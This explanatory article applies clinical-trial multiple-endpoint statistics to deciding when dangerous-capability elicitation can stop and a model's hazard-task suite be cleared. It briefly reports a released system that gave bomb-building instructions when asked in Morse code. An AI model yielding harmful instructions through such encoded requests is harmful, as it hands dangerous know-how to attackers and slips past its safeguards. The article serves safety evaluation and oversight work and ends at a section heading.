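# When to stop capability elicitation across many hazard tasks: multiple endpoints and the any-pathway rule

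## What is being decided when elicitation stops, and why do many tasks change it?

Dangerous-capability evaluation tests AI models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. Developers and government institutes do much of this testing before a model's release. A model rarely shows everything it can do in response to a first plain request, so testers work to draw out its abilities, a process called elicitation. Eventually they have to stop and conclude either that the model has the capability or that it probably doesn't. Medical statisticians have spent decades on the similar problems of when to end a drug trial early and what to conclude when a trial gives a drug several chances to show a benefit.

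The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from the leading developers, lists the usual elicitation techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompts that get a model to break a task into parts, access to tools such as a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and scaffolds, which are programs that take the model through repeated rounds of work. Some developers also use fine-tuning, which is further training on the kind of task being tested. According to AISI, research indicates that elicitation can improve performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. How much effort to put into elicitation depends partly on a judgment about who might misuse the model. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), ties the effort to the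 resources that the relevant attackers would have.

A hazard task is a test task on which success counts as evidence of a dangerous capability. One example might be exploiting a flaw in a particular kind of server. Evaluators want many such tasks because harm can come about in many ways. A pathway is a complete route, usually with several steps, from a model's abilities to a given harm. A suite is the whole set of hazard tasks for one capability.

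A model's output is partly random, so it may fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. Its ability on a task is therefore best described as a success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capability this way for individual reasoning problems. For a hazard task, the evaluator also has to set a danger threshold, p0, which is the lowest success rate per attempt that would be worrying. If the model succeeds at that rate or higher, the task counts as within its ability.

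Under the any-pathway rule, the dangerous capability is present if at least one hazard task reaches the danger threshold, because an attacker needs only one route that works. Showing that the capability is present therefore takes only one task, while clearing the suite, which means concluding that the capability is absent, takes all of them. That conclusion is false if even one task that reaches the threshold is overlooked.

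### More attempts and better methods

An evaluator who has seen only failures can either repeat the same run, with the same prompt, tools and time limit, or change something. Both are elicitation and both cost money, but they affect the evidence very differently.

Repeating an attempt measures the success rate under one method more precisely, whereas changing the method changes the rate itself. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a measured rate of harmful output can change with the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model or sampling method while the model stays the same, so the rate is not a property of the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI performance, concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration.

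*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system was released. Testers could have asked in plain English 299 or 2,990 times without finding the problem, because the extra requests would only have measured the system's response to plain English more precisely.

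The amount of work that a model may do in one attempt is also part of the method. Evaluators measure it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in one suite of narrow cyber tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. No model that AISI tested could finish a longer simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, on less than 30 million. An evaluator who capped that attack at 5 million tokens would have recorded only failures, however many times they repeated it, even though models could finish it with a larger budget. There is also no obvious place to stop raising the cap, because AISI found that on cyber tasks each doubling of the budget per attempt added about the same absolute amount to the success rate.

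It isn't always clear whether to spend a token budget on one long attempt or several shorter ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, splitting the budget raised the share of questions solved at least once from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the share rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. They used deliberately simple techniques, so they treat their results as a lower bound on what better elicitation could achieve.

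Sampling theory works very well for estimating a method's success rate from a limited number of attempts, but its results extend to better methods only by assumption. To conclude "the model can't do this" from "this method almost never works", an evaluator has to assume that no outsider will find a much better method, and repeating the old method doesn't test that assumption.

### The vocabulary of trials

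Most of the statistical terms needed here come from medicine, and one trial can illustrate them. The RATPAC trial tested whether a rapid bedside blood test for heart damage would help emergency departments send more patients home safely. PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, part of the University of Sheffield's online guide to flexible trial designs, redesigns that trial after the fact to show how early stopping works.

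An endpoint is an outcome that a trial measures. In RATPAC, the endpoint was whether a patient was ready to go home within four hours and then had no major adverse event for three months. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, from the US drug regulator, the FDA, defines primary endpoints as the basis for concluding that a study meets its objectives.

The null hypothesis is the claim that researchers assume until the data make it untenable, in this case that the blood test makes no difference. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means announcing that a useless blood test works. Researchers set in advance the highest probability of this error they will tolerate, called the level and written alpha. A type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, which here means missing a blood test that works. Power is the probability of avoiding that miss. The RATPAC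 planners assumed that half of all patients went home under standard care and that a rise to 55% would be worthwhile. To have 80% power to detect such a rise, with a 2.5% risk of wrongly declaring a benefit, they needed 3,130 patients.

An interim look is a planned analysis before all the data are in. In PANDA's redesign the first one comes after 1,659 patients. A futility boundary is a limit set beforehand for such a look, and a result worse than the limit ends the trial because success has become unlikely. PANDA puts it at a gain of 1.06 percentage points. If the blood test truly did nothing, the trial would have a 67% chance of ending right there. The option has a price, since a trial that never stops early now needs 3,318 patients, but with a useless blood test the average falls to 2,021. (The real blood test was in no danger of this. Among the first 1,659 patients the discharge rates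 were 30.5% with it and 14.4% without, which also shows how far off a planner's assumed 50% can be.)

These terms need care when applied to AI evaluation, because the model's success is the bad outcome. An evaluator who wants to clear a task has to start from the opposite assumption to the RATPAC team's. The null hypothesis is that the task is dangerous, meaning that the model succeeds at a rate of p0 or more, and the evaluator needs enough failures to reject it. A type I error is then clearing a dangerous task, and power is the probability of clearing a harmless one. Stopping too early for futility also has different consequences. A trial team that does so loses a useful blood test, whereas an evaluator may let a dangerous model through.

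### One task with no successes

Suppose that there is only one hazard task, and that the model has failed every one of n attempts. If its true success rate is p, and the attempts are independent of each other, it fails once with probability 1 − p and fails n times running with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Among all the rates that count as dangerous, p0 itself makes such a run of failures most likely. So if the run would be too improbable at p0, it would be more improbable still at any higher rate, and the evaluator can exclude them all together. At level alpha this requires

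(1 − p0)ⁿ ≤ alpha, or equivalently n ≥ ln(alpha) / ln(1 − p0).

When alpha is 5%, the numerator is almost exactly −3, and when p0 is small, the denominator is close to −p0. The answer is therefore about 3/p0, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Danger threshold p0 | Failures needed at 5% | Rule of three | Failures needed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 90 |
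| 1% | 299 | 300 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,603 |

Kaur uses the same 299 for a harm rate of 1% and traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who claimed zero complications in keyhole surgery that an accident that hasn't happened in n operations could still have a risk as high as 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can't rule out a 3% rate of doing so. Wang and colleagues apply the rule to AI, where a model with no successes in 128 attempts could still have a success rate as high as about 2.3%.

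The 5% is the chance that a task exactly at the threshold would produce 299 failures and so pass as harmless. The chance that a cleared task is dangerous is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible the danger was before testing. Tasks well above the threshold are much less likely to pass. For example, at a true rate of 2%, the chance of 299 straight failures is about 0.2%.

The rule can also fail to clear a task whose true rate is below the threshold. A task with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, will produce at least one success in 299 attempts about a quarter of the time, and then the evaluator can't clear it. One success leaves the question open after 299 attempts, because it doesn't prove that the rate is 1% or more. An evaluator who decided beforehand to tolerate one success would need 473 attempts.

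After 30 failures and no successes, a true success rate of 9.5% is still possible at the 5% level, even though the observed rate is zero and seems unlikely to change. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, an AISI tool that stops sampling once an estimate is precise or stable enough. To avoid stopping too early in cases like this, optstop collects more data when the estimated success rate drops below 1%, because finding a single rare success can be the whole point of the test, as AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains.

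Elicitation attempts may not be independent. Kaur points out that an expert who makes a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run only one trial. Attempts that share a prompt template also tend to fail together. With groups of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 3.4, so 299 attempts would be equivalent to roughly 88 independent ones.

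### Forty tasks

Now suppose the suite contains K = 40 hazard tasks. The danger threshold is p0 = 1% on every task, alpha is 5%, the attempts are independent, and the elicitation method is fixed before the first attempt. An evaluator who treats each task as the only one will make 299 attempts at each, for 11,960 in all.

These numbers are illustrative, and real evaluations look quite different. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a Google Gemini report with 5 to 30 attempts per challenge, and warns against treating such attempts as independent trials. The 1% threshold is also a choice. At that rate, someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, so a lower threshold might make more sense where attempts require few resources and failures go unnoticed.

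How much real-world risk a record of failures can rule out also depends on how much progress an attacker loses by failing. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four milestones and ten failed test attempts at each. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, this record is enough to conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the attacker keeps the progress made so far, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that success rates are no higher in deployment than in the test, which the test doesn't check.

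Even with all of that assumed away, it isn't obvious whether 299 attempts on each of 40 tasks are too few, enough or too many. Experience with drug trials suggests that so many tests call for a much stricter standard on each task, and so more attempts. In draft guidance quoted by RAPS, an outlet for regulatory professionals, the FDA notes that if a drug can succeed on either of two independent endpoints, each tested at 5%, the chance of a false positive is about 10%. With 40 endpoints it would be 87%. But the drug needs to succeed on only one endpoint, whereas under the any-pathway rule the evaluator clears nothing unless the model fails on every task, and 11,960 failures in a row already look like a great deal of evidence. At 10 million tokens per attempt, they would also use about 120 billion tokens for one capability of one model.

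## How do clinical trials decide when there are several primary endpoints?

Many diseases affect patients in several ways, so a trial often has more than one primary endpoint. Its planners must decide beforehand which combination of results will count as success. In the final version of its guidance, from October 2022, the FDA describes two main designs.

A trial with alternative primary endpoints succeeds if the drug works on at least one of them. The FDA's example is a burn drug that might make wounds close faster or reduce scarring. Either benefit would be worthwhile, and nobody knows in advance which to expect, so the trial measures both, which gives it two chances to succeed.

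A drug tested on co-primary endpoints must succeed on all of them. A migraine drug may have to relieve both pain and whichever other symptom bothers the patient most, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. A vaccine against several diseases typically has to work against each one. Dementia trials commonly require a benefit in both cognition (memory and thinking) and daily function, because a drug that only raises test scores may not make patients' lives easier. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* cites a list of disorders, including Alzheimer's disease, arthritis, depression and psoriasis, for which regulators require significant results on several endpoints.

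### Two tests with confusingly similar names

H₁ is the null hypothesis that the drug does nothing for endpoint 1, and A₁ is the alternative that it helps. With m endpoints, the hypotheses run up to Hₘ and Aₘ. The symbol ∩ (intersection) means that all the claims it joins are true, and ∪ (union) means that at least one of them is. A result is significant when the test rejects the null hypothesis for that endpoint.

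| | Union-intersection test | Intersection-union test |
|---|---|---|
| Trial design | Alternative primary endpoints | Co-primary endpoints |
| Null hypothesis | H₁ ∩ H₂ ∩ … ∩ Hₘ (no benefit on any endpoint) | H₁ ∪ H₂ ∪ … ∪ Hₘ (no benefit on at least one endpoint) |
| Alternative | A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₘ (benefit on at least one endpoint) | A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₘ (benefit on every endpoint) |
| Reject the null when | Any one result is significant | Every result is significant |

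In each name, the first word describes the results that lead to rejection and the second describes the null hypothesis.

*On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction* (Roy, 1953) introduced the union-intersection test for data with many variables. Roy called his approach the "Type I method", a name unrelated to type I errors. The test breaks a complicated null hypothesis into simple ones that must all be true for it to hold, so strong evidence against any one of them is enough to reject it. An ordinary two-sided drug trial test works this way. Its null hypothesis, that the drug makes no difference, combines the claims that the drug doesn't help and that it doesn't harm, and strong evidence against either claim is enough to reject it.

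The intersection-union test comes from quality control. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, a report that became a journal article in 1982, considered a buyer who wants to accept a product only if all its properties meet their standards. His example was upholstery fabric, for which an American standards body had nine requirements. Among other things, the fabric had to have a breaking strength of 50 pounds, survive 15,000 cycles of abrasion, keep its colour in water and pass a flammability test. Berger's null hypothesis was that the fabric falls short on at least one property. His test, which he wrote that he couldn't find in any textbook, checks each property separately at level alpha and accepts the fabric only if it passes every check.

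Berger proved that running all nine tests at the full level alpha, with no correction, keeps the probability of accepting an unacceptable fabric at or below alpha. An unacceptable fabric falls short on at least one property, say flammability. To be accepted it has to pass all nine checks, and it passes the flammability check with probability at most alpha. Having to pass the other eight as well can't raise that probability. The proof requires no assumption about how the properties are related. This is useful because, as Berger noted, it would be very hard to write down a realistic joint model of nine measurements when some are counts, some are continuous and some are probably correlated.

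Berger also found that a bad fabric is most likely to be accepted when it only just fails one standard and far exceeds all the others. It will almost certainly pass the other eight checks, so its chance of acceptance is close to the full alpha. A fabric that fails every standard has a much smaller chance. Using a 1952 result by the statistician Erich Lehmann, Berger added that, under some further conditions, no test of the same kind and level is better at accepting good fabric. Tests of this kind are those that, if they accept one set of measurements, also accept any better set.

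### The price of needing only one success

When a trial can succeed on any one of its endpoints, each extra endpoint adds another chance of a false positive. Statisticians call the probability of at least one false positive the family-wise error rate. For forty independent endpoints, each tested at 5%, this rate is 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰).

The final FDA guidance gives lower error rates than its draft did because it counts only errors in the drug's favour. A two-sided test at 5% has a 2.5% chance of falsely showing a benefit and the same chance of falsely showing a harm. At 2.5% per endpoint, the family-wise error rate is about 5% for two independent endpoints and 22% for ten, and it would be 64% for forty. Correlation between the endpoints may reduce this inflation, but it doesn't remove it unless the endpoints are practically the same.

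The usual corrections for multiple endpoints use p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. Without a correction, a result is significant at the 5% level when its p-value is 0.05 or less.

The Bonferroni method divides alpha by the number of endpoints, so with an alpha of 0.05 and forty endpoints, each one needs a p-value of 0.00125 or less. The probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most 40 × 0.00125, or 0.05, however the endpoints are correlated. But Hemerik (2026) points out in *Multiple Testing* that under strong positive correlation the true error rate is far below alpha, so the method is stricter than necessary. Planners can also divide alpha unequally, as long as they do it in advance, and give a larger share to the endpoints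 that matter most or look most promising.

Holm's procedure starts at the same limit, alpha/m, and relaxes it after each significant result. It compares the smallest p-value with alpha/m, the next smallest with alpha/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that isn't significant. Suppose that t of the null hypotheses are true. The first false positive must meet a limit of alpha/t or lower, because none of those t has been rejected before it. The chance that any of the t has a p-value that small is at most alpha, by the same sum as before. Holm's procedure therefore gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer effects.

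Simes's test is useful when the only question is whether the drug has any effect. With m endpoints, it compares the smallest p-value with alpha/m, the second smallest with 2 × alpha/m, and so on, and rejects the overall null hypothesis if any p-value is at or below its limit. If the endpoints are independent and the p-values are exact, the test's error rate is exactly alpha. Some kinds of dependence can raise the rate, although Hemerik notes that they are quite hard to find.

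Two invented trials with four endpoints each show how the methods differ at an alpha of 5%.

| | Trial A | Trial B | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Simes limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Second | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| Third | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| Largest | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

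In trial A, Bonferroni's method finds an effect on one endpoint and Holm's finds effects on two. In trial B, neither method finds any effects because no single result is strong enough. Simes's test rejects the overall null hypothesis in trial B, since four fairly small p-values together would be surprising if the drug did nothing, but it doesn't identify which endpoints the drug affects. The FDA guidance also describes the related Hochberg procedure, which uses Holm's limits but starts with the largest p-value. It would find all four effects in trial B significant, but its error rate can exceed the intended level when endpoints are negatively correlated.

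Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, asked the FDA whether it would accept a single test of the claim that the drug has no effect on any endpoint. Such a test can be more powerful than separate tests with a correction, depending on what the drug does. Pipper, Nordland and Holst (2025), in *A general approach to construct powerful tests for intersections of one-sided null-hypotheses*, compared a joint test of two endpoints with a test based on the smaller p-value. If the drug helps both endpoints equally and the two estimates are uncorrelated, the smallest-p-value test needs about twice as many patients as the joint test at very strict significance levels. If the drug helps only one endpoint, the joint test loses this advantage.

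This design raises a medical concern even when the error rate is perfectly controlled. According to *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation*, a trial can formally succeed on one endpoint although the drug does nothing for the other, or even makes it slightly worse. The union-intersection test isn't designed to exclude this, because it tests only for a benefit on at least one endpoint.

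### The price of needing every success

With co-primary endpoints, a trial must succeed on every endpoint, so the FDA sees no inflation of the false-positive rate to correct, but the requirement lowers the trial's power. If a drug works on two independent endpoints and the trial has 80% power on each, the trial will succeed on both only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). For 80% power overall, each endpoint needs about 89% power (the square root of 0.8), which the FDA rounds to 90%. With four independent endpoints at 80% each, the joint power would be 41%. Positive correlation between endpoints raises joint power, because a trial that succeeds on one is more likely to succeed on the others. The FDA still advises careful thought before using more than two co-primary endpoints, unless the extra ones are clinically very important.

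With only two endpoints, the increase in sample size is moderate. *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* gives an example in which the drug improves each outcome by half a standard deviation. A trial with one primary endpoint needs 64 patients per group for 80% power. With two alternative endpoints and a Bonferroni correction it needs 78, and with two co-primary endpoints it needs 83. The designs differ more than these sample sizes indicate, because 78 patients per group give about 80% power on each alternative endpoint separately. A drug that works on both, with independent results, would therefore have roughly a 96% chance of at least one success.

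Some people have proposed softening this by testing each co-primary endpoint at 6% or 7% instead of 5%. The FDA refuses because a looser standard would make it harder to interpret the effect on each aspect of the disease, all of which are supposed to be essential.

Niehaus and colleagues accept the FDA's reasoning if the goal is to be sure about each endpoint separately, but they argue that the rule can be far stricter than it looks if the goal is to limit wrong approvals. If a drug has no effect on either of two independent endpoints, and each is tested at 2.5% in the drug's favour, it passes both with probability 0.025 × 0.025, which is 0.0625%, or one in 1,600. Testing each at about 15.8% would raise that chance to 2.5% and give effective drugs a much better chance of passing.

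In *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*, Dickson, Durrant and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection for rare diseases, where there may be too few patients to make up for the lost power. They calculate that two endpoints with a correlation of 30% could each be tested at a two-sided significance level of 21.9%. A useless drug would then have about an 11% chance of passing each endpoint, but only a 2.5% chance of passing both.

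The arithmetic is correct for a drug that does nothing, but that isn't the worst case. Berger's worst case was a fabric that excels in everything except one property. Its medical counterpart is a migraine drug that works very well against pain but does nothing for nausea or any other symptom. This drug will almost certainly pass the test on pain, so its chance of being wrongly approved is the significance level of the other test, which is 2.5% under the FDA's rule and 15.8% under the relaxed one. The relaxed rule would make more sense if regulators had good reason to think that drugs that work on only one endpoint are rare, or if they didn't mind approving them. But in the second case, the endpoints shouldn't have been co-primary.

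### Equivalence testing

The standard way to show that two things are practically the same is an intersection-union test, so many people have used one without having heard of it. In Hemerik's example from food safety, scientists want to show that a new variety of potato contains about as much of a certain molecule as an existing one. An ordinary test can't show this, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the sample was too small.

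So the scientists choose a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and start from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large. It could be that large in either direction, which makes the null hypothesis a union:

The null hypothesis is H₀ = H₋ ∪ H₊, where H₋ is "new minus old is −Δ or less" and H₊ is "new minus old is +Δ or more".

The scientists test H₋ and H₊ separately, each at 5%, and conclude that the varieties are equivalent only if they can reject both. This procedure is called "two one-sided tests", or TOST. It needs no correction, because the new variety can't have both far too little and far too much of the molecule. At most one of the hypotheses is therefore true, and the scientists wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time. Drug regulators use the same procedure to decide whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in about the same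 amount as the original.

Equivalence testing, like clearing a hazard task, puts the burden of proof on whoever claims there is nothing to worry about. A small or noisy study will usually fail to show equivalence even when the two varieties are identical.

### Composite endpoints

Planners can also avoid the choice between "any" and "all" by merging several outcomes into one composite endpoint. A heart trial, for example, might count a patient as soon as they have a heart attack, have a stroke or die. The trial then makes a single comparison between the two groups, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. It also needs fewer patients, because the merged event is more common than any of its parts.

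A composite endpoint resembles a union-intersection test, but it applies the "any" rule to each patient rather than to the trial's result. A patient counts if they have any of the events, and the researchers then test the total. In a union-intersection test, the researchers test each outcome separately across all patients, and the trial succeeds if any outcome is significant. A composite can therefore succeed when no single component is significant. It can also miss a real effect on a rare component, because more common events make up most of the total.

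The FDA's example is RENAAL, a trial in patients with diabetic kidney disease. Its composite endpoint was the first occurrence of a doubling of creatinine in the blood (a sign of failing kidneys), end-stage kidney disease or death. Doublings of creatinine, a laboratory finding, made up 52% of these first events, end-stage disease 19% and deaths 29%. A patient whose creatinine doubled and who died a year later was counted only under creatinine in this breakdown. The FDA warns that a composite can look favourable even when the drug makes one of its more important components worse, so it wants trials to report every component separately.

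Trials can also merge outcomes by averaging the evidence. Dickson and colleagues recommend a global statistical test, which combines the results on all endpoints into one score and accounts for their correlation. They describe co-primary endpoints as testing an AND hypothesis, methods such as Holm's as testing an OR hypothesis, and their own test as testing an AVERAGE. In one of their examples, three endpoints with pairwise correlations of 0.4 have p-values of 0.049, 0.090 and 0.090. Only one of these is significant, and none would be after a Bonferroni correction, but the combined p-value is 0.021. When the drug shows almost no effect on the second and third endpoints, with p-values of 0.99, the combined p-value rises to 0.391. Averaging works well for a drug that has some benefit on every endpoint, but it can hide a strong effect on a single endpoint.

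## Which test fits the any-pathway rule, and does each task need a stricter standard?

Under the any-pathway rule, an evaluator needs a union-intersection test to declare the capability present and an intersection-union test to clear the suite. Only the first test needs a stricter standard on each task as the suite grows. An evaluator who requires 299 straight failures on each of forty tasks will clear a dangerous suite at most 5% of the time, just as with a single task. That 5% is easy to misread, though, and some other claims evaluators may want to make require more attempts.

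### One rule, two tests

The opposite of "any task is dangerous" is "all tasks are harmless", and this is why the two conclusions need different tests.

| | Declaring danger | Clearing the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of test | Union-intersection | Intersection-union |
| Null hypothesis | Every task is below p0 | At least one task is at or above p0 |
| Evidence needed | Enough successes on any one task | Enough failures on every task |
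| Type I error | False alarm | False clearance |
| Stricter standard per task? | Yes | No |

Some trial designs build in the same reversal. In *BOP2-ENR* (2026), a design for phase II drug trials, a drug can succeed either by producing a response or by keeping the disease from progressing for six months. The trial therefore ends for futility only if both outcomes look poor. When the drug has to be both effective and safe, the logic flips, and a bad result on either is enough to stop. (The design uses the term "co-primary" for endpoints of which one is enough, which is the opposite of the FDA's usage.)

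Even people who know some statistics mix up the two tests. Commenters on a statistics blog credited Berger with the union-intersection method, and he corrected them in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014).

*Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* explains that a union-intersection test is significant if the smallest p-value is significant, and an intersection-union test only if the largest is. In a hazard suite with equal numbers of attempts per task, both p-values come from the task with the most successes, because many successes give a small p-value against "this task is harmless" and a large one against "this task is dangerous". So the evaluator can check whether that task has enough successes to declare the suite dangerous, or few enough to clear it.

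Often the answer to both is no.

### Failing to show danger

Hemerik points out that a researcher who doesn't reject a null hypothesis makes no claim. So an evaluator who looks for danger and doesn't find enough evidence of it hasn't shown that the model is harmless.

Suppose the evaluator makes 30 attempts at each of 40 tasks. The model can't do 39 of them, but its true success rate on the other is 2%, twice the threshold. It will fail all 30 attempts at that task 55% of the time. The evaluator would then have 1,200 failures and no successes, even though the model exceeds the threshold on one task.

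More attempts shrink the uncertain region but don't remove it. With 299 attempts at a single task, zero successes are enough to clear it, and seven or more are significant evidence at the 5% level that its success rate is above 1%. Between one and six successes support neither conclusion. An evaluation policy therefore has to specify how to treat an undecided suite. Treating it as clear would shift the burden of proof, because the developer could then get a model cleared by testing it very little.

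### Why clearing needs no correction

Berger's argument about fabric carries over directly. If task j is truly dangerous, the evaluator clears the suite only if task j passes along with all the others, so

P(suite cleared) ≤ P(task j passes) ≤ alpha.

The limit doesn't depend on the number of tasks, K, or on how closely related they are. If a second task is also dangerous, clearing the suite by mistake becomes less likely. With two independent tasks exactly at the threshold, it happens at most 0.25% of the time.

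Software companies face the same distinction. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how the music service Spotify decides whether to release a product change. At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, has to improve, and every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, has to stay above a tolerated loss. They prove that the success metrics have to split alpha, while each guardrail can be tested at the full alpha. Extra guardrails can reduce power instead, because each is another chance to block a good change. In a hazard suite, the corresponding quantity is the power to clear.

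Dividing by the right number of metrics can make a large difference to the standard. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, the standard for each success metric is 2.5% (Schultzberg, 2026, *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*). Dividing by all twelve would give about 0.4%.

However, his informal explanation is too relaxed. He argues that if a change truly improves a success metric, releasing it is correct even if it passed a guardrail by mistake. But the guardrail is there to stop changes such as one that increases music listening and badly damages podcast listening. The guardrail's own test limits the error, because such a change will pass it at most 5% of the time. This case matters most for a hazard suite, since one dangerous task among 39 harmless ones is like Berger's fabric with a single flaw.

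The proof assumes that the test on each task is sound. If the attempts at a task come in groups that tend to fail together, 299 attempts may provide only as much evidence as about 88 independent ones, as in Kaur's example. A task at the threshold would then pass roughly 41% of the time instead of 5%, and well-run tests on the other 39 tasks wouldn't help if those tasks are harmless. The evaluator also has to keep every task in the suite, because quietly dropping one on which the model succeeded would invalidate the guarantee.

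### Why declaring danger does

Now suppose all forty true rates are just under 1%, so the suite is only just harmless. The evaluator makes 299 attempts at each task and declares the suite dangerous if any task has seven or more successes. A single task reaches seven by chance about 3% of the time, but at least one of forty independent tasks does so 73% of the time.

With Bonferroni's limit of 0.125% per task, the evaluator needs ten successes instead of seven on any one task, and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 4%. Schultzberg draws the same contrast between releasing a change and aborting an experiment. Aborting needs a correction across all the metrics because any one of them can trigger it.

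The correction makes real danger harder to declare. A task with a true success rate of 3% has a 79% chance of reaching seven successes but only a 41% chance of reaching ten. This matters less if the evaluator doesn't treat tasks that fall short of ten as clear, since a task with a 3% success rate has almost no chance of producing 299 straight failures. An evaluator who considers false alarms minor could also reasonably set alpha for them much higher than 5%. A false alarm mostly leads to unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release, and further testing can correct it.

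Bonferroni's method uses only the result from the worst task, so it ignores evidence when danger is spread across tasks. Suppose the model succeeds four times on each of the forty tasks. No task comes close to seven successes, let alone ten. But the total is 160 successes in 11,960 attempts, compared with about 120 expected if every rate were 1%, and a total that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand suites. The evaluator can be confident that at least one task is above the threshold without knowing which.

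*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) develops a way to combine evidence like this and still identify particular tasks, even when the evaluator checks the results repeatedly. It uses closed testing, the general method behind Holm's procedure. To declare task 1 dangerous, the evaluator must reject every combination of "harmless" hypotheses that includes task 1, such as "tasks 1 and 7 are both harmless". Forty tasks have about 1.1 trillion combinations, but the evaluator doesn't have to divide alpha among them. The evaluator can wrongly declare a harmless task dangerous only by rejecting the combination of all the tasks that really are harmless. If the test of that combination has an error rate of at most alpha, so does the whole procedure.

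### How a cleared suite can still hide a danger

If an evaluator clears all forty tasks with a 5% limit on false clearance, that doesn't make it 95% certain that the model is harmless, just as it wouldn't with a single task.

To see how much risk can remain, we can imagine testing 10,000 different models. We assume that each task has an independent 5% chance of being dangerous before any testing. We also assume that a dangerous task is exactly at the threshold, so it passes 5% of the time, and that harmless tasks always pass.

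| | Suite cleared | Suite not cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 tasks harmless | 1,285 | 0 | 1,285 |
| At least one task dangerous | 142 | 8,573 | 8,715 |
| Total | 1,427 | 8,573 | 10,000 |

Of the 8,715 models with at least one dangerous task, the evaluator clears 142, or 1.6%. This is below the proof's 5% limit because many of these models have several dangerous tasks, all of which would have to pass. But those 142 dangerous models make up 10% of the 1,427 models that the evaluator clears.

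The same result follows from Bayes's rule. A task that has passed is dangerous with probability

(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.26%,

and the chance that at least one of forty such tasks is dangerous is 1 − (1 − 0.0026)⁴⁰, or about 10%.

The 10% is consistent with the proof because the two percentages have different denominators. The proof limits how often an evaluator clears the suite when a danger exists, while the 10% is how often a danger exists when the evaluator has cleared the suite. Someone deciding whether to release a model usually cares more about the second percentage.

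The 10% also depends on fairly pessimistic assumptions. If each task has a 5% chance of being dangerous, testing reduces the chance that at least one is dangerous from 87% to 10%. With a 1% chance per task, it would fall from 33% to 2%. If dangerous tasks have true success rates of 2% rather than 1%, the remaining risk in the original example is only about 0.5%, because such tasks rarely go 299 attempts without a success.

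The remaining risk also depends on how dangers cluster across tasks. If the initial chance of danger is still 87% but at most one task is ever dangerous, the remaining risk is 25%, because a single test missing the danger is enough for a clearance. If instead the forty tasks are either all dangerous or all harmless, and the test results are independent given which is true, the remaining risk is practically zero.

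A shorter suite would not be safer. Testing one task alone would leave a remaining risk of only 0.26% for that task, but each of the other 39 possible dangers would keep its original 5% chance because the evaluator would not have looked for it.

The statistician Dennis Lindley raised a more general objection to significance tests in cases like these. *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials* (Lindley, 1998), his reply to a paper by Berger and Hsu, argues that judging whether a generic drug matches the original is a decision and not purely a matter of inference. A coherent analysis would also weigh the losses from each mistake, and he found that its results differ seriously from those of the usual tests. Clearing a model also calls for weighing these losses. A 10% remaining risk may be tolerable if the harm is a defaced website, but hardly if it is an epidemic.

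### When each task does need a stricter standard

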